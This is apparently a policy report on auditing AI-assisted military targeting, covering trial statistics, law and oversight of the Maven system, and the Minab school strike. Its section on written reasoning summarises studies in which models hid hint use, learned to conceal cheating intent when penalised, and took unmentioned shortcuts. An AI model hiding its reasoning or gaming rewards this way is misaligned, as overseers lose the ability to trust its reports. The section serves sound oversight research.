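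Some of Maven's advantage may come from putting eight or nine separate systems on one screen, a change the Pentagon's chief AI officer has called revolutionary. Shanahan says it is a fair question how much of the platform is AI and how much is the organisation and matching of data. Another comparison group, with the same map and databases but with the models switched off, would help to answer it. If that group were nine times as fast as one with the old systems, and the group with the models were ten times as fast, the models would account for little of the tenfold gain.

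Armed forces may resist exercises without AI. According to RUSI, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy indicates that exercises that don't incorporate AI will face review by cost officials. A trial in which half the teams use the model should meet that requirement, since the exercise as a whole still incorporates AI.

Staged roll-out suits real operations better. A force that can't train every unit at once draws lots to decide which units get the model first, then compares them with those still waiting. Suppose that over a month the error rate falls from 6% to 4% in the first units and from 6% to 5% in the waiting units. Something else, perhaps better weather, accounts for one point of the improvement, and the model for about one more. In a before-and-after comparison of the first units alone, both points would have seemed to come from the model. Commanders may object to withholding a useful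 tool in a war, but some units would have to wait for it anyway. Establishing which targets were wrong is harder, and in combat it may take months.

An auditor can test what a past decision depended on by replaying it with one input removed. Rerunning the model without one of the recorded documents shows whether its output depended on that document. To find out whether people depended on the model, the auditor can give new analysts the target folder without the model's output. Suppose 16 of 20 analysts approve a target when the folder includes the model's summary, and 6 of another 20 approve it without the summary. If those rates hold in general, 80 of every 100 analysts would approve with the summary and 30 without it. At most 30 of those 80 would have approved anyway, so at least 50 of the 80 approvals, or 63%, depended on the summary.

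That result applies to analysts like those in the test, but may not apply to the one who made the real decision. The new analysts also have no aircraft waiting overhead, and they may suspect that something went wrong, because people are rarely asked to re-examine a target unless there was a problem.

### Why 200 cases are not enough

Small trials usually can't detect improvements of the size a good model might bring. Suppose that in an exercise, teams without the model get 176 of 200 cases right (88%), and teams with it get 184 of another 200 right (92%). A contractor would probably advertise that errors fell by a third, from 24 to 16, but in a trial this small the difference could be due to chance.

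The standard error of the difference measures how much it would vary by chance from one such exercise to another. It is

√(0.88 × 0.12 / 200 + 0.92 × 0.08 / 200) = 0.030

The 95% range extends about two standard errors on either side of the observed difference of 4 percentage points, from about 2 points worse with the model to 10 points better. If the model made no difference, a gap of at least 4 points in either direction would still appear in about 18% of such exercises. The trial doesn't show that the model is useless, since the results are also consistent with an improvement of 10 points.

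If the true improvement were 4 points, a trial with 200 cases per group would detect it only about 27% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, testers would need about 880 cases per group. They would need more if the same few teams handled all the cases, because one unusually good team could shift the result.

Using the same cases in both groups can reduce this number. Different teams judge each case, one with the model and one without it, and the testers look only at cases where the results differ. If the teams with the model get 10 cases right that the others got wrong, and 2 wrong that the others got right, the net gain in 200 cases is again 8. Chance would produce a split that uneven about 4% of the time. If the numbers were 20 and 12, the gain would still be 8, but chance would produce such a split about one time in five. An auditor therefore needs both numbers, not just the difference.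 The cases that only the teams with the model got wrong should also be reviewed separately, because a model that fixes ten errors about trucks but introduces two about hospitals may not be an improvement.

### Why a model's written reasoning is weak evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but experiments show that this text can leave out the real cause of the output. Reading it therefore can't reliably replace trials, even though it would be much cheaper.

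*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton et al., 2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to the answer. One hint was a remark that a professor favoured a certain option, and another was in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly caused the change, but the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only 25% of these cases, and that of DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. An old label reading "military compound" in a target file could work like such a hint. The model might adopt the label and then give vehicles and fences as its reasons, without mentioning the label.

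Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem without planting any hints, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked models whether one thing was larger than another, and separately whether the second was larger than the first. Some models answered yes to both and gave plausible reasons each time. GPT-4o-mini did this at a rate of 13%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it reasoned at length, did so at a rate of only 0.04%. The same Claude model did badly in the test with hints, so a good result on one test of reasoning doesn't imply a good result on another.

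All of these models are now old, but the problem remains, and training can make it worse. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports an experiment that penalised a model for reasoning that revealed an intent to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to hide the intent and kept cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a similar effect that arose by accident. During a training run, a penalty meant for taking shortcuts also applied to what a model wrote in its reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, which could have passed for an improvement in behaviour, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what models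 write in their reasoning. An auditor should ask whether a supplier penalises reasoning, because a model that has learned to write acceptable reasoning may give no sign of what it relied on.

Written reasoning is more informative when a model can't solve the problem without it. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) found that on such tasks models needed a lot of help to hide what they were doing. Written reasoning about a long series of fuel and timing calculations may therefore be a fair guide to how the model reached its plan. But a model may not need written steps to judge that a building looks like a barracks, and its explanation could then have little to do with how it reached that judgement.

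Auditors can still use the reasoning to decide what to test. If a model writes that it relied on an intercepted call, they can remove the call and rerun the model several times. If the recommendation never changes, the call was not necessary. They should also remove documents the reasoning never mentions, starting with the oldest labels in the file, because in the hint experiments the model usually left out the real cause.

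## What law and policy require, and who may inspect the records

An armed force holds nearly all the evidence an auditor needs, including the logs, the review records and the test results. An audit therefore depends on what evidence the force must keep and whom it must let inspect it. Treaties and statutes bind a government until it changes them by a formal process. A directive binds the staff of the department that issued it, but the department's leaders can revise or waive it. Memoranda of principle and declarations between states are weaker still, since people can usually ignore them without penalty.

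### Duties under the law of armed conflict

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, though the Pentagon's Law of War Manual also requires feasible precautions. Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) that commanders can hardly verify a target if they don't know what information led the software to recommend it, or how the software weighed that information. This overstates the problem a little, because a commander who doesn't know why the software recommended a building can still send a drone to look at it, but can't treat the recommendation itself as verification.

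How much verification is feasible depends on the time and sources available, and the law judges people by the information they had or could reasonably have obtained. A record of verification should therefore list the sources people could have checked as well as those they opened. In the invented nomination N-417, an investigator would probably consider the report about the bus company available, because it was in the target file even though the summary left it out.

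Additional Protocol I also requires attackers, in case of doubt, to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that a place that normally serves civilians, such as a house or a school, is not in military use. Governments disagree about how much doubt triggers the rule. When Britain ratified the treaty, it declared that the rule for persons applies only when substantial doubt remains after an assessment, and does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. The Pentagon's manual used to deny that customary law contained any such presumption. A 2023 revision told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

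None of these versions gives a percentage, so an auditor can't test compliance by comparing a model's confidence with a legal threshold. It is more useful to record the evidence for and against military use, the name of the person who resolved the doubt, and their reason. By this standard, analyst A-22's worst entry is the one that deleted the word "suspected" without explanation.

The Geneva Conventions oblige states to search for people alleged to have committed grave breaches, such as wilfully killing protected persons, and to bring them before a court. The ICRC's study of customary law concludes that states must investigate war crimes allegedly committed by their own forces. An honest mistake is usually not a war crime, because the main offences depend on what the attacker intended or knew. Investigators therefore have to reconstruct what people saw and believed. For an AI-assisted strike,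 they need records of what the screen displayed, which sources people opened and the exact text they approved. Allegations may surface months later, so a unit that deletes its logs every week can destroy this evidence before anyone asks for it.

A German case shows the importance of preserving records early. In 2009 a German colonel in Afghanistan ordered an air strike on two stolen fuel tankers near Kunduz. The dead included many civilians. A victim's father argued that Germany had not investigated properly, but in *Hanan v. Germany* (2021) the European Court of Human Rights found the investigation adequate. The evidence included recordings of the radio traffic and thermal images from the aircraft, which the authorities had secured soon after the strike. If software had nominated the tankers as a target, those recordings would not have shown the information it gave the colonel.

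The treaties regulate conduct and leave record-keeping almost entirely to each state. Failing to keep logs might not by itself break a treaty rule, but a force without them would struggle to show that it had verified anything.

### American principles and the directive on autonomous weapons

The Secretary of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. The "traceable" principle calls for "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedures and documentation", and for staff who understand the technology. The "reliable" principle calls for explicit, well-defined uses and for testing within those uses, which comes close to requiring a role statement. Both principles concern how people build, describe and test a system, so a programme could satisfy them with good design documents without keeping a record of any nominations.

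In May 2021 the Deputy Secretary added six tenets for what the Pentagon calls Responsible AI: governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition life cycle, requirements validation, a wider "ecosystem" of allies and companies, and the workforce. The tenets are guidance. Alissa Czyz, who directed a recent Government Accountability Office review, described the document as "a memo, right, at the end of the day" in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

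The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is firmer. Its current public version (2023) requires realistic testing and data sources that are "auditable by" relevant personnel. Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding, although the Deputy Secretary can waive these approvals in cases of urgent military need. Before fielding, the officials must also confirm that someone will monitor changes in the weapon's data, surroundings and use. An auditor would want the same testing, auditable data, approvals and monitoring for a targeting model.

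But the directive covers only weapon systems, so it probably excludes Maven. A weapon system that finds, cues and ranks potential targets for an operator is covered as semi-autonomous, but the same detector running on an analyst's screen probably is not, even if the analyst can order a strike from that screen. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* raises a similar concern about policies that focus on the weapon when the autonomy may lie in a network of connected platforms. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the directive also does not apply to the CIA, and called for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers.

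The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. Just Security described the update as pending in late July, and no new text appears to have come out since, so the revision is either overdue or not public.

### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026), the administration's new name for the Pentagon, issued an AI strategy on 9 January that has different priorities. It states that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". It lists testing and certification among the areas where staff must remove "blockers", and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. On its face, this power covers the ethical principles, the tenets and the directive, but the board can't waive a treaty or an act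 of Congress.

The strategy also directs the Pentagon to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. If a supplier released four models a year, the Pentagon would need about 12,000 checked cases annually to show that each model made at most one error in 1,000 on one task, and it would have less than a month for each batch. Staff could keep using the old model for targeting until the new one had been tested, but the strategy makes rapid updating "a primary procurement criterion" and measures projects by how fast they deploy.

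In a speech reported by Air University, an Air Force institution, Secretary Pete Hegseth also redefined responsible AI as "objectively truthful" AI that the department uses securely and lawfully. The strategy requires models to be free of usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. Truthfulness and legality matter to an auditor, but the definition no longer includes traceability. Hegseth did not repeal the 2020 principles by name, and the 2023 directive still incorporates them. But the strategy orders the Pentagon's AI office to bring existing AI guidance into line, so the status of the "traceable" principle will remain uncertain until the revised directive appears.

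Parts of the strategy could still help an auditor. Every component must maintain a catalogue of its data and interfaces, and anyone who refuses the AI office's request for data has seven days to justify the refusal. Program managers must demand enough documentation for another company to connect its software without the main contractor's help. These measures are meant for developers, but an auditor could learn from the catalogue which logs exist and who keeps them.

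### What GAO found in October 2026

The Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examined how the Pentagon applies its own guidance. The office surveyed ten parts of the department, each about one AI project. The projects included tools for recognising targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions. According to NPR, four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Responsible AI tenets. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Six had identified risks in using their system in operations.

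The answers about monitoring matter most for an audit. If a program doesn't collect performance data in the field, an auditor who arrives a year later has only the original test results, which may come from a different model in different conditions.

More encouragingly, EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that seven officials expected continuous monitoring, and that nine components had set up oversight bodies or begun to. Some of the projects were also at an early stage, so their missing requirements may not have been written yet.

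Ten projects can't represent the 378 that the Pentagon had counted by February 2026, as GAO cautioned. Even if GAO had drawn the ten at random, a result of four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The survey covered procedures, so it can't show how often any of the systems was right. It ran from June to August 2025, before the new strategy, so the strategy can't have caused the gaps GAO found.

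The Pentagon authorised ten posts in 2023 for its Responsible AI Division, the office responsible for this work, but only three were occupied in February 2026. That is one person for every 126 known projects, though the department's components do most of the implementation. Officials told GAO that the division was unlikely to fill the vacancies. A council meant to resolve problems across the department did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. As of April 2026, the Pentagon had not finished 29 of the 64 lines of work it set itself in 2022 to carry out the tenets.

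GAO recommended that the Pentagon define the council's duties and deal with the staffing problem. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October.

### Britain, NATO and the Political Declaration

Britain's JSP 936 is more useful to an auditor than Directive 3000.09 in one respect, because it covers AI across defence, not only in weapons, and so would apply to a tool like Maven. NATO's first AI strategy, from 2021, has a principle of "Explainability and Traceability", which calls for systems to be "appropriately understandable and transparent". According to the Lieber Institute, the revised strategy keeps the principles but sets no goals for explainability.

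In November 2023 the United States and other countries adopted a Political Declaration on military AI. It calls for methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation that are "transparent and auditable", which is almost word for word the American principle of 2020. Sullivan objects that this covers what goes into a model but not the model itself. An auditor can partly make up for that by testing the model on known cases. An auditor has no similar remedy if the record of what the model returned on the day of a strike is missing, and the declaration doesn't clearly call for keeping that record.

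| Document | Force | Bearing on an audit | Covers software like Maven |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ethical principles, 2020 | Memorandum, which Directive 3000.09 applies to weapons | Auditable methods, data and documentation | Yes |
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Binds Pentagon staff; officials can waive parts | Auditable data sources, testing, monitoring | Probably not |
| UK JSP 936, 2024 | Binds ministry staff | Defined context of use, performance targets, evidence in proportion to risk | Yes |
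| NATO principles, 2021 | Agreed policy, with no court to enforce it | Traceable and understandable systems | Yes |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Not legally binding | Auditable methods, data and documentation | Yes |

Civilian logging rules such as the EU's exclude military systems, so they don't fill the gap.

### Bills in Congress

Congress could turn some of this guidance into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would require relevant systems to "maintain records of target selection data and logic", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, so auditors could study more than disasters. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*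 (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly supports the draft and added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

If the Pentagon accepted a language model's written reasoning as "logic", a program could comply without storing the inputs, model version, settings and threshold that an auditor needs for a replay. A requirement limited to weapon systems would also leave out decision support, as the directive probably does.

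The draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies and largely endorses autonomous weapons. It would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) conclude in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that the moves in Congress leave important gaps in the protection of civilians.

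None of this was law in early December. The House and Senate each released a version of the bill on 8 December, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that they had not yet settled their differences. A requirement kept in the final act would be the first in this field that the Pentagon's board could not waive.

### Who may inspect

A duty to keep records is of little use if only the people who made the decision can read them. The table compares the possible inspectors in the United States.

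| Inspector | What they can reach | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Commanders | Everything their own units hold, immediately | They would be judging their own operations |
| Pentagon inspector general | Classified records across the department | The Secretary can stop an audit on national security grounds, but Congress must hear of it |
| Congressional committees | Classified briefings, budgets, subpoenas | Few technical staff |
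| GAO | Classified records and interviews, through cleared staff | It can recommend changes but not order them |
| Courts | Evidence in cases that get as far as a hearing | Judges rarely review decisions about military targets |
| Suppliers | The model and their own tests | They sell the product and may not see how people use it |
| Outside experts | Published material, unless they hold a clearance | No right of access |

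Commanders are the only inspectors who can stop a faulty model within a week, so they need the figures first. But other people will believe an audit only if the auditor's career doesn't depend on the result. The working group that advises on approvals under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 does not meet that standard, because it consists of the department's own employees and service members.

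The inspector general is also inside the Pentagon but reports to Congress as well as to the Secretary. The office has already examined how the Pentagon governs and buys AI, and published a redacted report, *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025). The office closes a recommendation only after verifying that managers have acted on it. The same practice would suit a targeting audit, because a unit might promise to raise a threshold and never do so.

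Congress has the greatest formal power, but it has to know what to ask for. NOTUS has reported that leaders of the House defence committee did not know how the military was using AI. A committee that asked for "information on Maven" would probably get a briefing. It would learn more by asking for the role statement, the results of the most recent test on planted errors and the number of unresolved cases.

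American courts offer little opportunity to inspect the records. In 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, and its owners sued, arguing that the government had been wrong to connect them with Osama bin Laden. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2010 because it considered the decision to strike a political question that judges may not review. NSPM-11 also states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. A court-martial could examine the logs if the military charged one of its own members, but it would do so to decide that person's guilt, not to measure a model's error rate.

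GAO and the inspector general therefore seem the best candidates, provided they can hire people who can run a calibration test. GAO is more independent because it works for Congress, and its work on the Patriot missile showed that it could critically examine a success rate claimed by the military.

### What a supplier can see on a classified network

When a company uses an AI model over the internet, its prompts go to the supplier's servers, where the supplier can log them. A classified network is separate from the internet, so the supplier delivers a copy of the model, which runs on computers that the government controls or has approved for secret work. The prompts and answers normally stay there. The supplier learns about them only if the government or another contractor shares information, or if its own cleared staff work on the system. Even those staff should see only what their jobs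 require.

In Maven's case, the record would probably be split among several organisations. Anthropic would know how it trained and tested Claude and which versions it delivered. Palantir would know how the platform assembled a prompt and which standing instructions it added. The military would hold the target files and records of its decisions. Anthropic's statement that it had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations fits this arrangement. With the record split this way, a supplier can be an important witness about its model but be unable to confirm whether the model nominated a particular building.

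Contracts could give auditors access to each part by requiring suppliers to preserve old versions and share test results. The Pentagon may be slow to learn which terms work. In a separate review, GAO found that the department's policies did not require officials to collect lessons from AI purchases, such as useful terms on data rights or testing.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

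The January strategy gave officials 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. Anthropic refused to accept that language for Claude. It wanted to keep two exclusions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The refusal led to both the Pentagon's order to its vendors and Anthropic's lawsuit.

Anthropic argues that Claude isn't reliable enough for weapons, and a supplier knows things about its model's failures that a customer may not. The Pentagon argues that the law and the chain of command should decide how the military fights, and that a company should not be able to withdraw a tool in the middle of a war. The White House's June memorandum made the Pentagon's position general policy. Under it, no company may have the ability to disable or degrade a system that the military depends on, or to change it materially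 without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, with exceptions of up to one year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

Both sides were arguing about control over use, not access to evidence. Anthropic's exclusions would have been hard to enforce on a network where it couldn't see the prompts, so the company would have depended on the Pentagon's own reports. An auditor with access to the logs could have checked compliance without giving the company any power over operations. The same auditor could have checked whether uses allowed under "any lawful use" were lawful. The memorandum prohibits suppliers from being able to switch off or alter a system, but it doesn't prohibit read-only inspection or independent testing.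 Suppliers may still hesitate to ask for either, because they have just watched a competitor lose its Pentagon work and have reason to avoid looking difficult.

One clause in the memorandum could make audits easier. If the government must approve every material change to a model, its approvals would form a dated list of versions, kept independently of the supplier. An auditor could compare that list with the version recorded for each nomination.

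### Secrecy and ways to work within it

The military has good reasons to keep target files and thresholds secret, but those reasons apply much less to other facts, such as whether a role statement exists, how many cases testers checked, or how many oversight posts are empty. GAO published the number of empty posts without revealing anything about a target.

Auditors with security clearances can read the secret material and publish conclusions that leave it out. But the department being inspected usually controls clearances and access, so it could delay an auditor it disliked. Few people have both a clearance and the necessary technical skill, and many of them have worked for the military or its contractors. Letting GAO choose the auditors, and requiring the Pentagon to give Congress written reasons for refusing anyone, would reduce the department's power to delay auditors but would not fix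 the shortage of qualified people.

Sealing a record protects the evidence in it until someone has a good reason to open the record. It doesn't help people who want to know now whether a model works. The armed force keeps the full record, and an outside office holds its chain values. The grounds for opening the record have to be set beforehand, and might include a credible allegation of a war crime, a court order or the passage of ten years. If the force decides case by case, it will be most tempted to refuse when the record is most embarrassing. American criminal courts handle secret evidence under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, which allows a judge to replace a classified document with a summary.

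Summary figures could show the public how often nominations are wrong. Suppose the Pentagon published, after a year's delay, that independent checkers had examined a random sample of 600 nominations from all commands and found 540 military, 12 civilian and 48 unresolved. Readers could work out that between 2% and 10% of the sample was wrong, while an enemy would learn very little. A breakdown by terrain and type of vehicle would be far more useful to both auditors and enemies, so it should go only to auditors with security clearance. Monthly figures for a single command would also be risky to publish, because the counts might be small enough for someone to match one to a known strike.

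The public couldn't check such a summary, and a department that drew its own sample could choose easy cases. The figures would be credible only if cleared auditors had drawn the sample and were free to say publicly if they disagreed with the published version. The auditors would also need the sealed records, to check that nobody had removed nominations before the sample was drawn. Together, the three measures answer most of the secrecy objection for routine performance. They work less well for a single disputed strike, such as the one in Minab, where the military's inquiry remains unpublished and even a careful summary may reveal how the target got onto the list.

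Officials may also worry that an enemy would use an admitted error rate as propaganda. It probably would, but withholding the rate has drawbacks too. With no official figure for Maven's accuracy in Iran, the old 60% figure has circulated instead.

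## What is known and not known about the Minab school strike

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. A teacher who survived put the first explosion at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later, according to Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths in war. The school had begun sending pupils home because of the war, but many parents said they had half an hour or less to fetch them.

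A fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council reported 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Airwars, which identified victims by name, reached the same two numbers, though one count may draw on the other. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, but in April the county prosecutor lowered the toll to 156, including a fetus. Higher figures still circulate, such as the toll of more than 175 that Stewart and Ali (2026) attribute to Iranian officials in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.

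### Who fired the missiles, and at what

The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military inquiry had found US forces likely responsible. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), conceded on 19 May that the Pentagon's inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us."

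The UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and that neither a stray missile nor an attack on the military compound next door explained the damage (Associated Press, in Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). Human Rights Watch (2026) had already concluded in early March that accurate guided weapons hit the area. If both conclusions are correct, the missiles hit where they were aimed, and the mistake was in choosing the target.

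*UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission as finding that the United States acted with "the requisite mental element of recklessness" and that its failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence". Press accounts differ on which war crime the mission named. Anzalone quotes a passage about an indiscriminate attack, while EconoTimes quotes one about targeting a civilian object. According to Shalev, the mission wrote to the US government three times and got no reply, so it probably judged the American checks without seeing the target folder. The White House called the Human Rights Council's work "unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility.

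Cooper said the investigation was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also alleged in March that schools in Iran were being used to launch attacks, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. To apply that claim to Minab, an investigator would need evidence that Iranian forces were using this school.

### How a school stayed on a military list

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), and it used to be inside the base's perimeter. Amnesty International used satellite images to date the wall between them to some time from 2013 to 2016, according to Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*. The Washington Post dated the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and found that a play area was visible on Google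 Earth by 2017. The school also had a public website, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

The fullest account of the American side comes from a Bloomberg investigation published in September, which cites people involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. Erfan (2026) retells it in detail in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. US databases had listed the compound as a military site for years. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the compound had changed and logged this in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, so the people who later prepared targets never received the correction.

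The New York Times (2026) offers a possible reason for the neglect. Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which concentrated on Iranian missiles, China and North Korea. When the war made the navy a priority, old entries about naval sites became much more important than when analysts had last looked at them.

No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site before the strike, according to Bloomberg's sources. The Pentagon had cut these specialists by about 90%, and CENTCOM's own team had shrunk from ten people to one. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that a handful of posts returned during the war. If each review took two hours, for example, ten specialists working eight-hour days could review 1,000 targets in 25 working days, but one would need 250.

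### Maven's part and the disputed warnings

According to Bloomberg's sources, the Maven Smart System listed the school site among its recommended targets for the first day. They also said that some CENTCOM staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that work on proposed target lists took minutes, down from hours in earlier conflicts. Some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab.

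Three people gave CNN a different account of the warnings, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. They said the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence. They also said that the military ignored repeated warnings for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike. Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* reports that senior commanders approved the strike lists despite the alerts.

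Both accounts could be true. The platform with the alerts may not have been Maven, or a reviewer may have seen an alert that never reached the staff relying on Maven. An alert about a record's age is also different from a warning that the site looks like a school. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, some of whom may have reason to blame software, their commanders or another office.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon maintains that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that human commanders decide on strikes. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person made the final call. Bloomberg also described Maven as informing a human decision.

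### What has changed since

CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Palantir says one purpose is to catch errors "that human review missed". The military has added more open-source information and strengthened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. By November, Time's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) was describing the company as focused on civilian protection.

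Erfan reads the update as repairing the gap that contributed to the strike. The update arrived within months, which suggests that such a check was technically possible, but it doesn't suggest that Palantir had earlier agreed to provide one. American courts generally don't accept later repairs as proof of earlier fault, partly because companies might otherwise avoid making them.

None of the accounts includes test results for the new checks. An auditor could give Maven old files on sites that have since become schools or clinics, mixed with files on sites still in military use, and count how many of the changed sites it flags and how many false warnings it produces. The auditor would also need to track what happens after each warning, because Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases and someone must pass each correction to the office that owns the record. The 2019 correction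 failed at that step, and corrections prompted by Maven's warnings could fail there too.

### The unpublished inquiry

The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reports that military staff completed only the first two stages of the battle damage assessment within a week of the strike. These stages determine whether a strike hit and damaged its intended target. The Minab strike could have passed both checks, because a precise strike on a wrongly chosen building still hits and damages its intended target.

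The next stage is a wider review of all the available intelligence, usually by the Defense Intelligence Agency. As of early July, nobody had ordered it. One source told CNN that the review could not run alongside an independent investigation by a general from outside CENTCOM. The general submitted his findings in April, but an official said the causes needed further study because the mistakes went back years. Other sources said CENTCOM had let only a few officers see what investigators learned from interviews, even though commanders still launching strikes could have used it.

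More than two dozen senators asked in July for an unclassified account, and the Pentagon replied that the investigation was continuing. Bloomberg's sources said in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold it back until after the midterm elections. The elections took place on 3 November, but the report still appears to be unreleased.

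### The six questions applied to Minab

The table lists what an auditor would need for each of the six questions at the start of this report. "Public" includes claims from unnamed officials.

| Question | Record that would answer it | Public | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was Maven for? | Role statement, contract and training material in force on 28 February | Palantir and some staff had different expectations | Any written role |
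| What did it receive and return? | Database entry with its dates; raw output and screen for this site | The entry listed an IRGC facility; Maven recommended the site | The component, model version and exact output |
| How often was it right? | Independent check of a random sample of first-day recommendations | One wrong target | An error rate |
| Could its confidence be believed? | Any score shown, results for similar sites, date of the last check | Reports of warnings about old intelligence | Whether this target had a score at all |
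| What did people do? | Names, times, sources opened, alerts dismissed, text approved | No civilian-harm review; reports that commanders ignored warnings | The review record |
| What did Maven change? | Earlier target lists; reruns with altered inputs | Some work took minutes instead of hours | Whether staff would have chosen the site anyway |

Palantir's reply and the staff's reported expectations give incompatible accounts of Maven's role. If the documents excluded checks for stale data from that role and staff had read them, the staff misused Maven by relying on it for those checks. If training or sales material suggested that Maven would check for stale data, Palantir or the Maven office would share responsibility for the misunderstanding. If no document addressed these checks, whoever approved Maven for this work had not assigned a necessary task to anyone.

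The record of outputs should also show how a database entry for a compound became an aimpoint, the exact spot a missile is meant to hit. Satellite images showed at least seven explosions along about 325 metres, so the attack probably had several aimpoints. The database may have listed the school building separately as military, or it may have listed only the compound, leaving a planner or program to choose the buildings. In the second case, the planner or program had another chance to detect the playground.

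A single strike is almost no evidence of how often Maven is right. The 2024 test figures that Air Force Times cites in covering the strike don't help either, because a detector could have correctly recognised the school as a two-storey building without changing the database's description of its function. To look for similar mistakes, investigators could compare every first-day target with public maps and lists of schools and hospitals, then have analysts examine a random sample of the rest.

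The record's age may have been a better guide to how far to trust it than any confidence score. Suppose that 2% of listed sites change use each year and nobody corrects the entries. After ten years, about 18% of the entries would be wrong (1 − 0.98^10). The real rate is unknown, but the military could estimate it by re-examining random samples of records of different ages. Reviewers could then see each entry's date and, based on these checks, how likely an entry of that age is to be out of date.

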